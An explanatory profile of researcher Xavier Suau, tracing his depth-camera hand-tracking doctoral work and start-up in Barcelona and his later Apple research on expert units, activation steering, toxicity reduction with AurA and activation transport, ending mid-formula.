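# Xavier Suau: from depth-camera vision in Barcelona to machine learning research at Apple

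## Depth cameras, hand tracking and a start-up in Barcelona, to 2014

Xavier Suau is a machine learning researcher at Apple. He studies generative models, which write text or make images, and how to change what they produce by adjusting numbers inside them as they run. He trained in computer vision and received his doctorate in 2013 from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona, with a thesis on analysing the human body from depth-camera images. Around the same time, he and three colleagues from the university founded Fezoo, a gesture-recognition company.

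The publication list on his old research group's site, UPC's *Xavier Suau*, begins in 2010 with two conference papers on reconstructing 3D surfaces. A method for tracking heads and hands followed in 2011. In 2012 he added a longer journal version of it, a new way of describing depth images, a live demonstration of fingertip recognition and a public dataset. He finished his thesis in 2013, and in May 2014 Fezoo presented its application, Gestoos. He and his colleagues at Apple have since developed several methods for steering language and image models. His staff directory entry, The Org's *Xavier Suau*, gives his post there as Senior Research Scientist.

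### Units, activations and steering

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a sequence of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. Each number in a layer's output is called a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. To compute an activation, the network typically multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. The weights are set during training, while the activations vary with the input.

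A generative language model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). To write, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many image models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written prompt.

Developers usually alter such a model by fine-tuning, which changes its weights through further training on chosen examples. Activation steering instead uses a little extra code to raise, lower or replace some activations while the model runs. The weights stay the same, so removing the code restores the original model.

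Steering can also harm a model, and perplexity is one way to measure this. Researchers run the model on existing text and record the probability p it gives to each token that comes next. Perplexity is exp(−average of ln p). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, so a rise after an intervention is a sign of damage.

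### What a depth camera measures

Suau's doctoral work used depth images, in which each pixel records the distance from the camera to the nearest surface. These images are called 2.5D data because the camera captures only the side of a person or object that faces it.

In his thesis *Human body analysis using depth data*, supervised by Josep R. Casas and Javier Ruiz-Hidalgo, Suau (2013) described two major advances in the field. Early methods used a single colour camera and had to infer everything from colour. The first advance was to film a scene with several colour cameras and match points between the views, which yields positions in space and helps when one body part hides another. However, these rigs were cumbersome and expensive, and they needed careful calibration. The second advance was the commercial depth camera, a single sensor that measures distances directly and is quick to install.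 *A Survey on Human Motion Analysis*, by researchers in the United States and Germany, also credits depth sensors with opening new approaches to a problem that had been studied for decades.

The thesis also lists as an advantage that depth cameras use infrared light, so changes in lighting do not affect them. This is true in a living room in the evening but less so outdoors, where infrared from sunlight can drown out the camera's signal.

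For tracking, the great gain is scale. In an ordinary photograph a small head may belong to a child nearby or an adult far away. If the distance is known, the apparent width follows from a short formula:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 525 pixels, a head 0.2 m wide spans about 52 pixels at 2 m and about 26 at 4 m. A program that has the distance at each spot can therefore search there for only one size of head.

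### From the head to the hands

Suau's tracker depends on that calculation. It finds the head first, because a head is large and has a fairly constant shape, and then looks for hands only where the head's position makes them likely. Alcoverro, Suau and colleagues set out the steps in *Gesture Control Interface for immersive panoramic displays*, a manuscript for a 2013 journal article.

For a foreground pixel, the program takes an ellipse of about 17 by 23 cm, the size of an adult head, and works out how large it would appear at that pixel's depth. It slides this template across a rectangular search zone and scores every position. A pixel of the template earns a point in any of three cases:

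- it lies outside the ellipse, and the image shows background there;
- it lies inside the ellipse, and the image shows something in the foreground at about the depth of the head;
- it lies outside the ellipse, and the image shows something in the foreground, but at a clearly different depth.

The position with the most points is the new estimate of where the head is. The last case matters when somebody walks behind the user. In a plain silhouette, the two bodies would merge and the outline of the head would disappear. With depth data, the second person counts as background because they are far enough away.

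The size of the search zone changes from frame to frame. It widens when the user moves fast or the match gets poor, and otherwise stays narrow, which reduces computation. Its width is σ + (1 + μ)H, where H is the apparent width of the head and σ grows with the head's recent sideways movement. The term μ depends on the quality of the match, M, on a scale from 0 to 1: μ = exp(−M/(1 − M)). With a perfect match, μ is 0 and the zone is one head wide plus the allowance for movement. At M = 0.5, μ is about 0.37. With the worst match, μ is 1 and the zone is two heads wide plus the same allowance. The height follows the same rule.

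To find the hands, the program places an imaginary box in front of the body and moves it with the head. It treats dense clusters of points inside the box as possible hands, merges those that are very close together, discards small ones and keeps at most the two nearest the camera. This assumes that users hold a hand out in front of them to give a command, which is reasonable for television but rules out, for example, a gesture made with the hand resting on the knee.

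The program distinguishes open hands from closed ones by their visible area, which it converts from pixels to square centimetres. An open hand facing the camera covers roughly 70 to 90 cm² and a fist 20 to 30 cm², so the threshold is 50 cm². The program will classify a hand turned edge-on as closed, even if the fingers are extended.

To test the head tracker, the researchers marked the true head position by hand in just over 400 frames and compared the full scoring rule with a version that used only the first of the three cases. The reduced version lost the head twice and needed a restart each time. The full version's error never exceeded 10 pixels, about the radius of the head in that footage. The result is good evidence that depth helps, though the researchers compared the method with a weakened form of itself rather than with a rival method.

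For the hands, they measured the 3D distance between the estimated position and a manually marked centre. The test covered five gestures and 285 frames, only about ten seconds of video at an ordinary frame rate. The average error was 2.6 cm for a push and 2.9 cm for the gesture that asks for a replay. When the user drew both hands apart, it was 2.4 cm for the right hand and 3.8 cm for the left. Fast movements roughly doubled the error, to 5.9 cm for a hand moving up and down and 6.6 cm for one drawing a circle. The marked centres could themselves be off by a few centimetres, so the test could not reliably show errors much smaller than the lowest of these.

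Tracking became much faster over the first year. The first newsletter of FascinatE, the European television project that paid for the work, reported more than 20 frames per second with a time-of-flight camera, which measures how long light takes to return (FascinatE, 2010). Ten months later the project reported 68 frames per second and an error below 6 cm, a little lower than the tracker's later error for the circle gesture (FascinatE, 2011). The journal paper on the tracker, *Real-time head and hand tracking based on 2.5D data* (Suau Cuadros, Ruiz Hidalgo and Casas Pla, 2012; Suau Cuadros is Suau's full surname), stressed robustness when something partly hides the user or the user moves fast.

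### Hands, feet and fingertips

Suau's earlier method looked for hands in a box in front of the body. His next method looked for the shape of an extremity, without assuming where it would be. *Oriented radial distribution on depth data* (Suau Cuadros, Ruiz Hidalgo and Casas Pla, 2012) applied it to end-effectors, a robotics term that for a human body means the head, hands and feet.

The oriented radial distribution (ORD) gives each point of the depth image a number that is high at extremities and low on flat areas. A point in the middle of the chest has neighbours on every side, while a point at the tip of a hand has them only towards the wrist. The size of the neighbourhood determines what counts as an extremity. The fingertip system that Suau and his colleagues built on ORD used a radius of 12 cm, which suits a hand at the end of an arm, and one of 3 cm, which suits a finger at the end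 of a hand.

Suau also tried a different approach to the same problem in *Detecting end-effectors on 2.5D data using geometric deformable models* (Suau Cuadros, Ruiz Hidalgo and Casas Pla, 2013). A later paper, *Time consistent estimation of End-effectors from RGB-D data*, classes this approach to pose estimation as a level set method. Such methods spread a front step by step over a surface, and on a body the front reaches the extremities late.

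Fingertips are harder to detect than hands because they are small and hide one another, and a program must also identify which finger each one belongs to. *INTAIRACT* (Suau, Alcoverro and colleagues, 2012), a live demonstration at a computer vision conference, does this in two steps. The program first classifies the whole gesture by comparing the ORD pattern of the hand with stored, labelled examples and taking the label of the most similar ones. Each example includes the positions of its fingertips, so once the program has identified the gesture, it also has the visible fingers and their rough arrangement. It then takes the peaks of the ORD in the new image as candidate fingertips and fits the expected arrangement to them by graph matching, so it has to consider only one hand pose instead of every possible one.

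The purpose was to let users give many commands with a few gestures. A user had nine gestures to remember and could combine them with movement, much as on a trackpad. For example, moving four fingers up opened a menu and moving them down closed it.

The tests used recordings of four people. Gesture classification was scored by the F-measure, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real gestures that the program detects. ORD scored 85.8%, raw depth values 67.7%, and the best of the general-purpose 3D descriptors 49.9%. Using a tenth as many examples lowered the score by only about 6%.

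The researchers compared their two-step method for locating fingertips with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, modelled on a well-known system for labelling body parts in depth images. The forest placed 58% of fingers correctly using depth alone and 60% using depth and ORD, while the two-step method reached 68%. That is a clear lead, but it still leaves about one finger in three wrong, which is a lot for an interface where the command depends partly on which finger is used. Adding ORD improved the forest only slightly, which suggests that most of the two-step method's advantage came from knowing the gesture first. The whole system ran at about 17 frames per second after the group moved the ORD calculation to a graphics card, which made that calculation 70 to 140 times faster.

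Training such a system takes thousands of frames with every fingertip marked, which is tedious to do by hand. The group instead recorded people wearing a coloured glove, so that a program could find the fingers in the colour image and label them in the matching depth image. The user needs no glove at run time. The group used the same method to create *ColorTip*, a public UPC dataset dated 23 October 2012. It has seven training sequences of 600 to 2,000 depth frames, with seven subjects, nine gesture labels plus one for "no gesture", and the name and image position of each fingertip. The gestures deliberately vary a lot between performances. Public depth datasets were scarce at the time, and the thesis presents this one as a contribution in its own right. A full article on the method, "Real-time Fingertip Localization Conditioned on Hand Gesture Classification", appeared in *Image and Vision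 Computing* in 2014.

### Television without a remote control

FascinatE, a television project, funded the tracker and gave it its first use. The project ran from February 2010 to July 2013 with a budget of €9.5 million and eleven partners, including the BBC, Technicolor and the camera maker ARRI, according to UPC's *FascinatE*. It aimed to film live events as a single panorama and let viewers choose which part to watch. In October 2010 the partners filmed a Premier League match at Chelsea's ground as test material. Channel buttons weren't enough for moving around a panorama, so UPC's job was to let viewers do it with their hands. Suau was also one of three UPC authors on the project's requirements report, *End User, Production and Hardware and Network Requirements* (Ruiz-Hidalgo, Casas and colleagues, 2012).

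The partners showed a first version in September 2011 at IBC, a broadcasting trade fair. A fuller version existed by June 2012, the date on UPC's *Panoramic TV Control* (2012). As Alcoverro and colleagues described it, a viewer took control with an "OK" sign. A finger on the mouth then raised the volume, a hand at the ear lowered it, a cross in front of the mouth muted the sound and joined hands paused the picture. To move around the panorama, the viewer closed a hand, dragged the scene and let go, and to zoom, the viewer closed both hands. The software switched gesture recognition off during dragging, because with both running it detected gestures that nobody had made.

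Suau's tracker handled dragging, while the fixed gestures relied on a method by Adolfo López-Méndez, another doctoral student in the group, which used random forests on depth data. Its main technique was clipping, which treats any depth more than a set distance in front of or behind the point being examined as exactly that distance away. This keeps the trees from learning the background, such as furniture. The group trained the method on five people, tested it on four others, and scored it by the area under a curve that reflects both missed gestures and false alarms, with 1 as the ideal. The average score was 0.21 without clipping and 0.50 with a limit of 15 cm, though the score for the pause gesture fell from 0.25 to 0.11. The hands come together in that gesture, and clipping may have removed too much of the context needed to recognize it.

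Fifteen people then tried the whole system and rated it from 1 to 5. They found the information on screen easy to understand (4.50) and the system easy to learn (4.31). They rated navigating the panorama 3.47 and gave the lowest mark, 3.19, to the statement that the system responded effectively to their gestures. Alcoverro and colleagues attributed the weak result for navigation to the choice of gesture, because users did not find it comfortable or intuitive to grab at a virtual tablet in mid-air. That is plausible, given how small the tracking errors were. The 3.19 suggests that recognition was also a problem, and the scores for the fixed gestures support this.

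### Fezoo and Gestoos

By then four members of the group, Suau, López-Méndez, Marcel Alcoverro and Albert Gil, had founded a company called Fezoo to sell touchless interaction. Its first public showing recorded by the university was an augmented-reality application for the Mobile World Centre, a showroom on Plaça Catalunya in Barcelona. UPC's *Xavi Suau appears in TVC for the opening of the Mobile World* reported that Suau had been on the Catalan evening news as co-founder and developer. The item is undated but most likely from February 2013, because the centre had opened the day before, in the week before that year's Mobile World Congress.

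Gestoos, an application for controlling devices by hand gesture, came next. UPC's *Gestoos presented by Fezoo* announced a talk about it for "tomorrow Tuesday May 6th", a date that matches 2014. Suau, Alcoverro and López-Méndez were to introduce it at the same showroom with Germán León of the Barcelona design company Exipple. People could already register to get the application before its release. According to the university's notice, Fezoo's technology came from the founders' doctoral research.

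The Gestoos name outlasted the start-up, Exipple. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists Gestoos as a platform from Exipple. By April 2020, according to CompassList's *Gestoos*, it was a company with León as co-founder, Alcoverro as chief technology officer, €2.5 million in funding from 2018 and a product that alerts drowsy drivers.

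## Joining Apple and finding expert units, to 2023

Suau was working at Apple by July 2018, when he published a paper from an Apple address. His starting date is uncertain, but it was most likely after May 2014, when he was still presenting Gestoos for Fezoo. According to The Org, which places him in the Barcelona area, he also taught mathematics at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, from 2012 to 2015.

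Two co-authors of the 2018 paper, Luca Zappella and Nicholas Apostoloff, later worked with Suau on language models. Zappella earned his doctorate at the University of Girona, spent a couple of years at Johns Hopkins University and worked at Metaio, an augmented-reality company. By September 2018 he was in an artificial intelligence research team at Apple, as he told his old research group, ViCOROB, in *An interview with Luca Zappella* (2018). Apostoloff has an Oxford doctorate in computer vision and worked on motion capture and facial capture before moving to agricultural robots. He joined Apple in August 2015, according to The Org's *Nicholas Apostoloff*. All three had therefore worked in computer vision before turning to language, and their method for language models grew out of research on image networks.

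### Shrinking image networks

*Principal Filter Analysis for Guided Network Compression* (2018), by Suau, Palakkode and colleagues, describes a way to make image-recognition networks smaller. These networks contain filters, small grids of weights that slide across a picture and respond to a particular pattern, and many filters in a layer respond almost identically. The researchers ran a trained network on a set of images and recorded each filter's strongest response to each image. From the correlations between these responses, they estimated how many filters each layer needed. They then repeatedly removed one of the two most similar filters in a layer until only that number remained, and retrained the smaller network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network called VGG-16 became eight times smaller and 0.4 percentage points more accurate. The paper was later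 retitled *Filter Distillation for Network Compression*.

The method relies on activations, while several rival methods used only the weights. Because activations depend on the images, one network can shrink in different ways for different tasks.

Suau and his colleagues also used activations to find out what a network had learned. Apple's patent *Semantic coherence analysis of deep neural networks* describes a score for how well each layer separates labelled examples of a concept. For instance, a face-recognition network may also have learned something about age. The score identifies the layer where age groups separate best, and a developer can train a small age classifier on that layer's output. Suau's co-inventors were Moussa Doumbouya, Zappella and Apostoloff, and the patent was granted in November 2023, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Xavier Suau Cuadros*. All four also worked on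 an open-source toolkit for this kind of analysis, which Welsh, Koski and colleagues describe in *Dataset and Network Introspection ToolKit (DNIKit)*.

### Finding expert units

The patent's method scores whole layers. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff looked instead at single units in Transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models. They wanted to know whether these units specialise in particular concepts, as researchers had already found for filters in image networks.

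They defined each concept with two sets of 100 to 1,000 example sentences, one set containing the concept and the other not. The sentences came from OneSec, a collection in which each sentence has one keyword labelled with its dictionary sense. This gave 1,641 concepts. For 1,344 of them, the sentences without the concept also lacked the keyword. The other 297 were homographs, where both sets contained the same word with different meanings, such as "note" for a reminder and "note" for a musical tone.

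A unit produces one activation for every token, so longer sentences yield more values. The researchers kept only the highest, which gives each unit one score per sentence. They then used average precision to measure how well that score separates the two sets of sentences.

Expert units are those with a high average precision for a concept. For example, if two of five sentences mention birds, sorting all five by a unit's score might place the bird sentences first and third. Precision at each point in the list is the share of sentences so far that mention birds. It is 1/1 at the first bird sentence and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is their mean, about 0.83. It would be 1 if both bird sentences were at the top and (1/4 + 2/5)/2, or 0.325, if both were at the bottom.

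Such units were common, but each concept had only a few. The researchers examined 221,184 units in RoBERTa-L, a model that reads text but does not generate it. Among the ordinary concepts that at least one unit detected with an average precision of 0.95, the median concept had seven such units. Related concepts shared many of their best units. The concepts that overlapped most with "chair" in the sense of a seat included "table", "bed" and "cup", while "director" and "administration" were among those that overlapped most with "chair" in the sense of a professorship.

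Homographs were much harder. In RoBERTa-L, nearly every ordinary concept had a unit with an average precision above 0.90, but many homographs had none. Some of the expert units may therefore detect words more than meanings. A unit that reacts only to the word "bird" would do very well on the ordinary test, because the word never appears in the other set of sentences.

In the 2020 paper, the researchers also proposed using expert units to compare models with little computation. They measured the share of concepts for which a model had a near-perfect unit and compared it with the model's published results on standard language tests. The squared correlation averaged 0.833, against 0.408 for model size. However, each correlation rested on at most five models, and the researchers had chosen the threshold for "near-perfect" to maximize the correlation. The threshold stayed stable when they split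 the tests into two groups, but with so few models the result is only suggestive.

### Steering with expert units

If a unit detects birds in the text a model reads, raising that unit might make the model write about birds. The 2020 paper included a first trial of this, and Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, developed it into a full method, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They started from a formula for the probability of a text x given that it should contain a concept c:

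p(x | y = c) ∝ p(y = c | x) p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the text as ordinary language, p(y = c | x) is the probability that the text contains the concept, and ∝ means "is proportional to". With invented numbers, a sentence about a school friend might have p(x) = 0.02 and a 5% chance of being about birds, for a product of 0.001. A sentence about sparrows might have p(x) = 0.004 and a 90% chance, for a product of 0.0036, which makes it the more likely of the two. The word "bird" repeated twenty times is certainly about birds, but its p(x) is close to zero, so the product is too.

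The formula is standard probability. Geoffrey Hinton's 1999 work on products of experts provided a way to interpret it, as two models whose multiplied probabilities favour text that satisfies both. Earlier systems for steering language models had used a separate component to assess whether text matched the concept. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff added the hypothesis that a trained language model already contains this second expert in its expert units, so nobody has to train or attach another one.

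OpenAI researchers had found something similar in 2017, a single "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They used an older type of network and found the neuron by training a classifier on the network's activations. Suau and colleagues needed no classifier, and their ranking works in much larger models, for any concept for which someone can collect example sentences.

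The method has three steps:

1. Rank all units by average precision for the concept.
2. For each of the top k units, compute its mean score over the sentences that contain the concept.
3. While the model writes, fix those k units at these means, whatever the input.

For example, if a unit's scores on three bird sentences are 4, 5 and 6, the program holds it at 5. The 2020 version used the median. Because each score is the unit's highest activation in a sentence, the unit stays near its usual peak at every token, which may be one reason large values of k damage the text. Finding the units for one concept took about 37 seconds on a graphics card.

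The bird example shows the effect of k. The researchers gave GPT2-L, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the opening "Once upon a time" and fixed more and more of the 414,720 units they had examined. With none fixed, the model wrote about a friend who taught English. With 40 it mentioned a horse, with 60 an invasion of house sparrows, and with 80 ancestors who flew on "chicken-like air wings". At 200 units, or 0.048% of the total, it just repeated the word "bird"; in the formula's terms, p(y = c | x) had outweighed p(x).

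Other examples suggest that the units can represent a word's meaning as well as the word itself. When the researchers steered the model towards "lead" as an advantage in a race, it generated text about somebody starting at the front and rising to the podium. When they steered it towards "lead" the metal, it generated text about nickel, zinc and copper. Neither passage contained the word "lead". These are single passages, though, and the paper has no count of how often this worked.

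Average precision also helped predict when the method would fail. For "smoke", "gold" and "retirement", the best unit for each scored above 0.99, and the model worked the concept into a story about unicorns. For "work", the best unit scored only 0.85. With 40 units fixed, the text was unrelated to work, and with 70 or more, it became ungrammatical.

### Equal numbers of "he" and "she"

Suau and colleagues ran a quantitative test on gender bias. They combined 61 occupations with 17 sentence openings to make 1,037 contexts, such as "The nurse said that". For each context, they had GPT2-M, a smaller model with 345 million parameters, write 100 continuations at each of several values of k. They then looked for what they called the parity point, the value of k at which "she" or "her" became as likely as "he" or "his".

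They compared expert units with two other methods. FUDGE uses a separate network, trained on ten million generated sentences, to predict whether a topic will come up later in the text, and adjusts the probability of each next token accordingly. PPLM-BoW repeatedly shifts the model's internal state to make words from a chosen list more likely. The researchers measured the perplexity of the resulting text with an older model, GPT. The median values at parity were:

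| Method | Steering towards "woman" | Steering towards "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 |

Steering with expert units achieved parity in every context, and its perplexity never rose above 80.4, while FUDGE's reached 150 in some contexts. Steering towards "woman" used a median of 15 units, or 0.0067% of those examined, and steering towards "man" used a median of about 4. The paper reports that as few as 3 units can be enough to steer this model.

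The researchers ran FUDGE and PPLM-BoW with default settings and a list of just one word, "woman" or "man". Both methods might have done better with more tuning, and the researchers acknowledged that a richer list could improve them. The one-word list is probably part of the reason FUDGE's text often repeated that word. At the strong settings some contexts needed, the chance of "woman" or "man" appearing was over 90%. With expert units, it stayed close to its normal level.

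The number of units needed also reflected the model's original bias. Steering towards "man" took more than 20 units in only 16 contexts, 15 of them about nurses. Steering towards "woman" took more than 20 in 38 contexts, including ones about warriors, priests and police officers. Across occupations, the correlation between the initial bias and the number of units was −0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man", with different signs because the bias runs in opposite directions. A developer could estimate the number of units needed from the bias before steering.

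Equal use of pronouns is a narrow kind of fairness, and at least some of the stereotype remained in the paper's examples after the pronoun changed. In one printed continuation of "The warrior desired that", the warrior wants to be with her lover, and in another she hopes to bear children.

### Inducing a concept and removing one

A high average precision shows only that a unit's activation correlates with a concept. The steering tests are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the units and the text changed as a result. Damage from interfering with any 30 units might also have shifted the pronouns, so, as a control, they steered "The nurse said that" towards "man" and "The doctor said that" towards "woman" using different sets of units. They fixed the activations of the top 30 units, then of each successive 30 down the ranking, and also of ten random sets of 30.

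The top 30 units had the strongest effect in both cases, and the effect tended to weaken further down the ranking. It rose again for units 121 to 150 in the nurse example and 91 to 120 in the doctor example. The ranking is therefore useful but imperfect, perhaps because it scores each unit separately and leaves out how units work together. The control covers only two contexts, but together with the parity results it is good evidence that expert units can cause a concept to appear.

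When Suau and colleagues set expert units to zero, the concept did not go away. It should have been suppressed if the units are, as they described them, a natural mechanism that the model uses to generate text. Other units may carry the same information and compensate. Zero may also be a poor choice of "off", since a unit's usual activation without the concept can be some other number. The evidence supports the claim that these units are sufficient to induce a concept, but not that they are necessary for it. This was a serious practical limit because developers often want to remove something, such as aggressive language. The group returned to the problem in 2024 with AurA, a method for reducing toxic text.

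### Keeping what image training discards

Between these two language projects, Suau worked on how image networks learn without labels. In a common form of this self-supervised training, a program makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give both the same output. The network learns to recognise a horse at any angle, but it also learns to discard information about angle and colour that a later task may need. For example, colour can show whether a fruit is ripe.

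An alternative is a network whose output changes in a known way when the image changes, a property called equivariance. In *Homomorphic Self-Supervised Learning*, Keller, Suau and Zappella (2022) showed that such a network does not need two altered images, because comparing two parts of its output for one image is equivalent to comparing its outputs for two altered images. In tests with small images, the two approaches gave similar accuracy, such as 48.3% against 46.1% for rotation on CIFAR-10. But equivariance had to be built into the network, and nobody knew how to do that exactly for all commonly used alterations.

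In *DUET*, Suau, Danieli and colleagues (2023) instead trained the network to be approximately equivariant. DUET arranges the output as a grid. The row totals describe the content of the image, and training makes them match for two versions of the same photograph. The column totals describe how the image was altered, and training makes them peak at the true angle, brightness or hue. They therefore preserve information about the alteration that ordinary training discards. By changing the column totals and passing the grid to a second network that draws images, the researchers could rotate or recolour a picture without editing the original.

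When cropping and brightness were the only alterations, a simple classifier using DUET's output reached 50.2% on CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, against 45.0% for SimCLR, a standard self-supervised method. With SimCLR's full range of alterations, DUET's lead shrank to 0.9 points, 62.2% against 61.3%. DUET also had trouble with left-right flips, because cars in the photographs already face both ways and the network cannot distinguish a flipped photograph from an original.

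## Reducing toxic text and transporting activations, 2024 to early 2025

In 2022, Suau's group could make a language model write about a concept but could not reliably stop it from doing so. The group's next two steering methods addressed this. AurA, from 2024, reduces the activity of the units that respond to toxic (rude, insulting or hateful) text. Activation Transport (AcT), presented in 2025, moves activations towards the values they take in text of the desired kind, so it can add or remove a concept.

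Pau Rodríguez (in full, Rodríguez López) worked on both methods. According to his online CV, he joined Apple in November 2022 after more than three years in Montreal, at Element AI and then ServiceNow Research. According to his personal site, prlz77, he has a doctorate in deep learning and computer vision from Barcelona, and his main interest is methods that learn from fewer labelled examples. That interest suits steering, which uses a few hundred or a few thousand sentences to define a concept.

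Marco Cuturi joined for AcT and brought expertise in optimal transport, the mathematical theory behind it. His speaker biography, LOGML's *Marco Cuturi*, lists the subject among his research interests, and he co-wrote a book on computing optimal transport with Gabriel Peyré in 2019. He recounts in Khipu's *Marco Cuturi* that he took his doctorate at the École des Mines de Paris in 2005, taught at Princeton and Kyoto, worked at Google Brain and moved to Apple in January 2022.

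### Turning units down instead of off

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) first tested setting the expert units for toxicity to zero. In MPT-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, zeroing a small number of units reduced toxicity only 1.1-fold. Zeroing more than about 2,000 raised both perplexity and toxicity. Halving the activations instead, with the best number of units, reduced toxicity 2.3-fold and raised perplexity by 0.92. Turning down random units raised perplexity but barely changed toxicity, so the choice of units mattered.

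With halving, a developer still has to tune how many units to change and by how much for every model. AurA derives both from the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a given unit, this is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A sentence's score is again the unit's highest activation over its tokens. With two toxic sentences and five others, there are ten pairs, and if the toxic sentence scores higher in eight of them, the AUROC is 0.8. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a detector that ranks sentences at random has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the proportion of toxic sentences. For average precision, which the group used in 2022, the random baseline changes with that proportion and is about 0.2 when a fifth of the sentences are toxic.

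AurA changes every unit with an AUROC above 0.5, multiplying its activation by

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

An AUROC of 0.8 gives α = 0.4, which reduces an activation of 5 to 2. A perfect detector would have α = 0, reducing its activation to zero, but in the models the researchers examined, even the best detectors kept roughly 20 to 30% of their activation.

A developer can write this change into the model's weights. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and AurA multiplies that sum by α before the layer applies its simple function. Multiplying the weights and the constant by α has the same effect. In the earlier example, inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and −3 gave a sum of −2. With α = 0.4, the weights become 0.2 and −1.2, and the sum becomes −0.8, or 0.4 times −2. The altered model needs no extra code and runs as fast as the original.

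### AurA in tests

Suau and colleagues found the units using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments, which people had labelled for a public competition. They tested seven models of 1.5 to 40 billion parameters on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 99,000 sentence openings for measuring how readily a model produces toxic text. Each model wrote 25 short continuations for each of 5,000 openings, and a separate classifier judged them. The score is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. On this strict measure, the models scored between 33% and 40% before any change.

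The table compares AurA with zeroing. For zeroing, the researchers searched for the number of units that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by 2 or more. The figures in brackets are changes in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Zeroing, tuned for each model | AurA, no tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.1-fold (−0.17) | 1.3-fold (−0.96) |
| Falcon-7B | 1.1-fold (−0.01) | 2.1-fold (+0.52) |
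| Falcon-40B | 1.0-fold (−0.01) | 1.6-fold (+0.24) |
| MPT-7B | 1.1-fold (+0.06) | 1.8-fold (+0.34) |
| MPT-30B | 1.1-fold (+0.06) | 1.6-fold (+0.26) |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 2.9-fold (+1.94) | 1.7-fold (+1.98) |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7-fold (+0.54) | 2.2-fold (+0.72) |

AurA's best result was on Mistral-7B, but tuned zeroing did better on both measures for that model. Zeroing also reduced toxicity more on Llama 2, though the model's average on five tests of reasoning and knowledge fell by about four points. Suau and colleagues pointed out that these two models use a newer type of layer than the others. They argued for AurA because it works on every model without a search, while zeroing does little for most of them and badly damages a model if the number of units is wrong. This is a good argument for using AurA by default, but a weaker one for a developer who has only one model to ship and can run the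 search once.

AurA's small effect on perplexity depends largely on its formula for α. When the researchers applied one constant factor to every MPT-7B unit with an AUROC above 0.5, perplexity rose above 1,000. AurA adjusts the same units but raised perplexity by 0.34, because most of them have an AUROC barely above chance and the formula hardly changes them.

AurA was less effective when the prompt was itself toxic. On Mistral-7B, toxicity fell 3.2-fold after harmless prompts but only 1.5-fold after toxic ones. AurA also reduced factual recall. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, fell from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of this drop came from the marking, which accepts only exact matches. When asked where a baseball team comes from, the altered model lost the point for answering "The Orioles come from Baltimore" instead of "Baltimore". When the researchers accepted such answers,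 the drop was still about nine points.

They also combined AurA with written instructions, using a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow them. Asking the model to be polite reduced toxicity 1.28-fold on average, and adding AurA increased the reduction to 2.35-fold. Hostile instructions made toxicity 1.58 times as common, and AurA then halved it. Told to say nothing nice, the original model wrote that giraffes are stupid, while the model with AurA described them as large, hoofed mammals. AurA hardly helped when the model was told to write like a combative, unethical and foolish person. The researchers suggested that AurA had not found the units for foolishness or a lack of ethics because the Wikipedia comments don't capture those traits.

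Toxicity classifiers are known to overestimate the toxicity of text containing swear words or the names of social groups, so the researchers also asked people to compare continuations with and without AurA. Five people judged each pair. Continuations with AurA were less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%, with no difference in the rest. But they were also less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, they were less coherent in half of cases. The reduction in toxicity is therefore real, but AurA reduces coherence more than perplexity on Wikipedia suggests.

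### Optimal transport by sorting

AurA can only shrink activations, and its strength can't be adjusted. Many methods from other groups instead add a fixed amount to each activation. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2025), Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues argued that such changes can push activations outside their range during training, with unpredictable effects on later layers. Their alternative, AcT, accounts for all the values a unit tends to have, not just the average.

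For each unit, they collect a source list A, such as its activations on toxic sentences, and a target list B, such as those on harmless ones. Each sentence contributes one number, the unit's average activation over the tokens, which did less damage in their tests than the maximum that AurA uses. They then look for the way to turn the values in A into those in B with the least total change. This is an optimal transport problem, often pictured as reshaping a pile of sand while moving the grains as little as possible.

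This calculation is hard with many units at once, but for a single unit it only takes sorting. The plan that minimizes the total squared distance sends the smallest value in A to the smallest in B, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. For A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {2, 6, 10}, it sends 1 to 2, 2 to 6 and 3 to 10, for a total of 1 + 16 + 49 = 66. The reverse pairing would total 81 + 16 + 1 = 98.

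Storing sorted lists for every unit would take too much memory, and new activations will fall between the listed values. The version that the researchers tested, Linear-AcT, therefore fits a straight line to the sorted pairs by least squares:

T(a) = ωa + β, where ω = Σãb̃ ÷ Σã² and β = m_b − ωm_a

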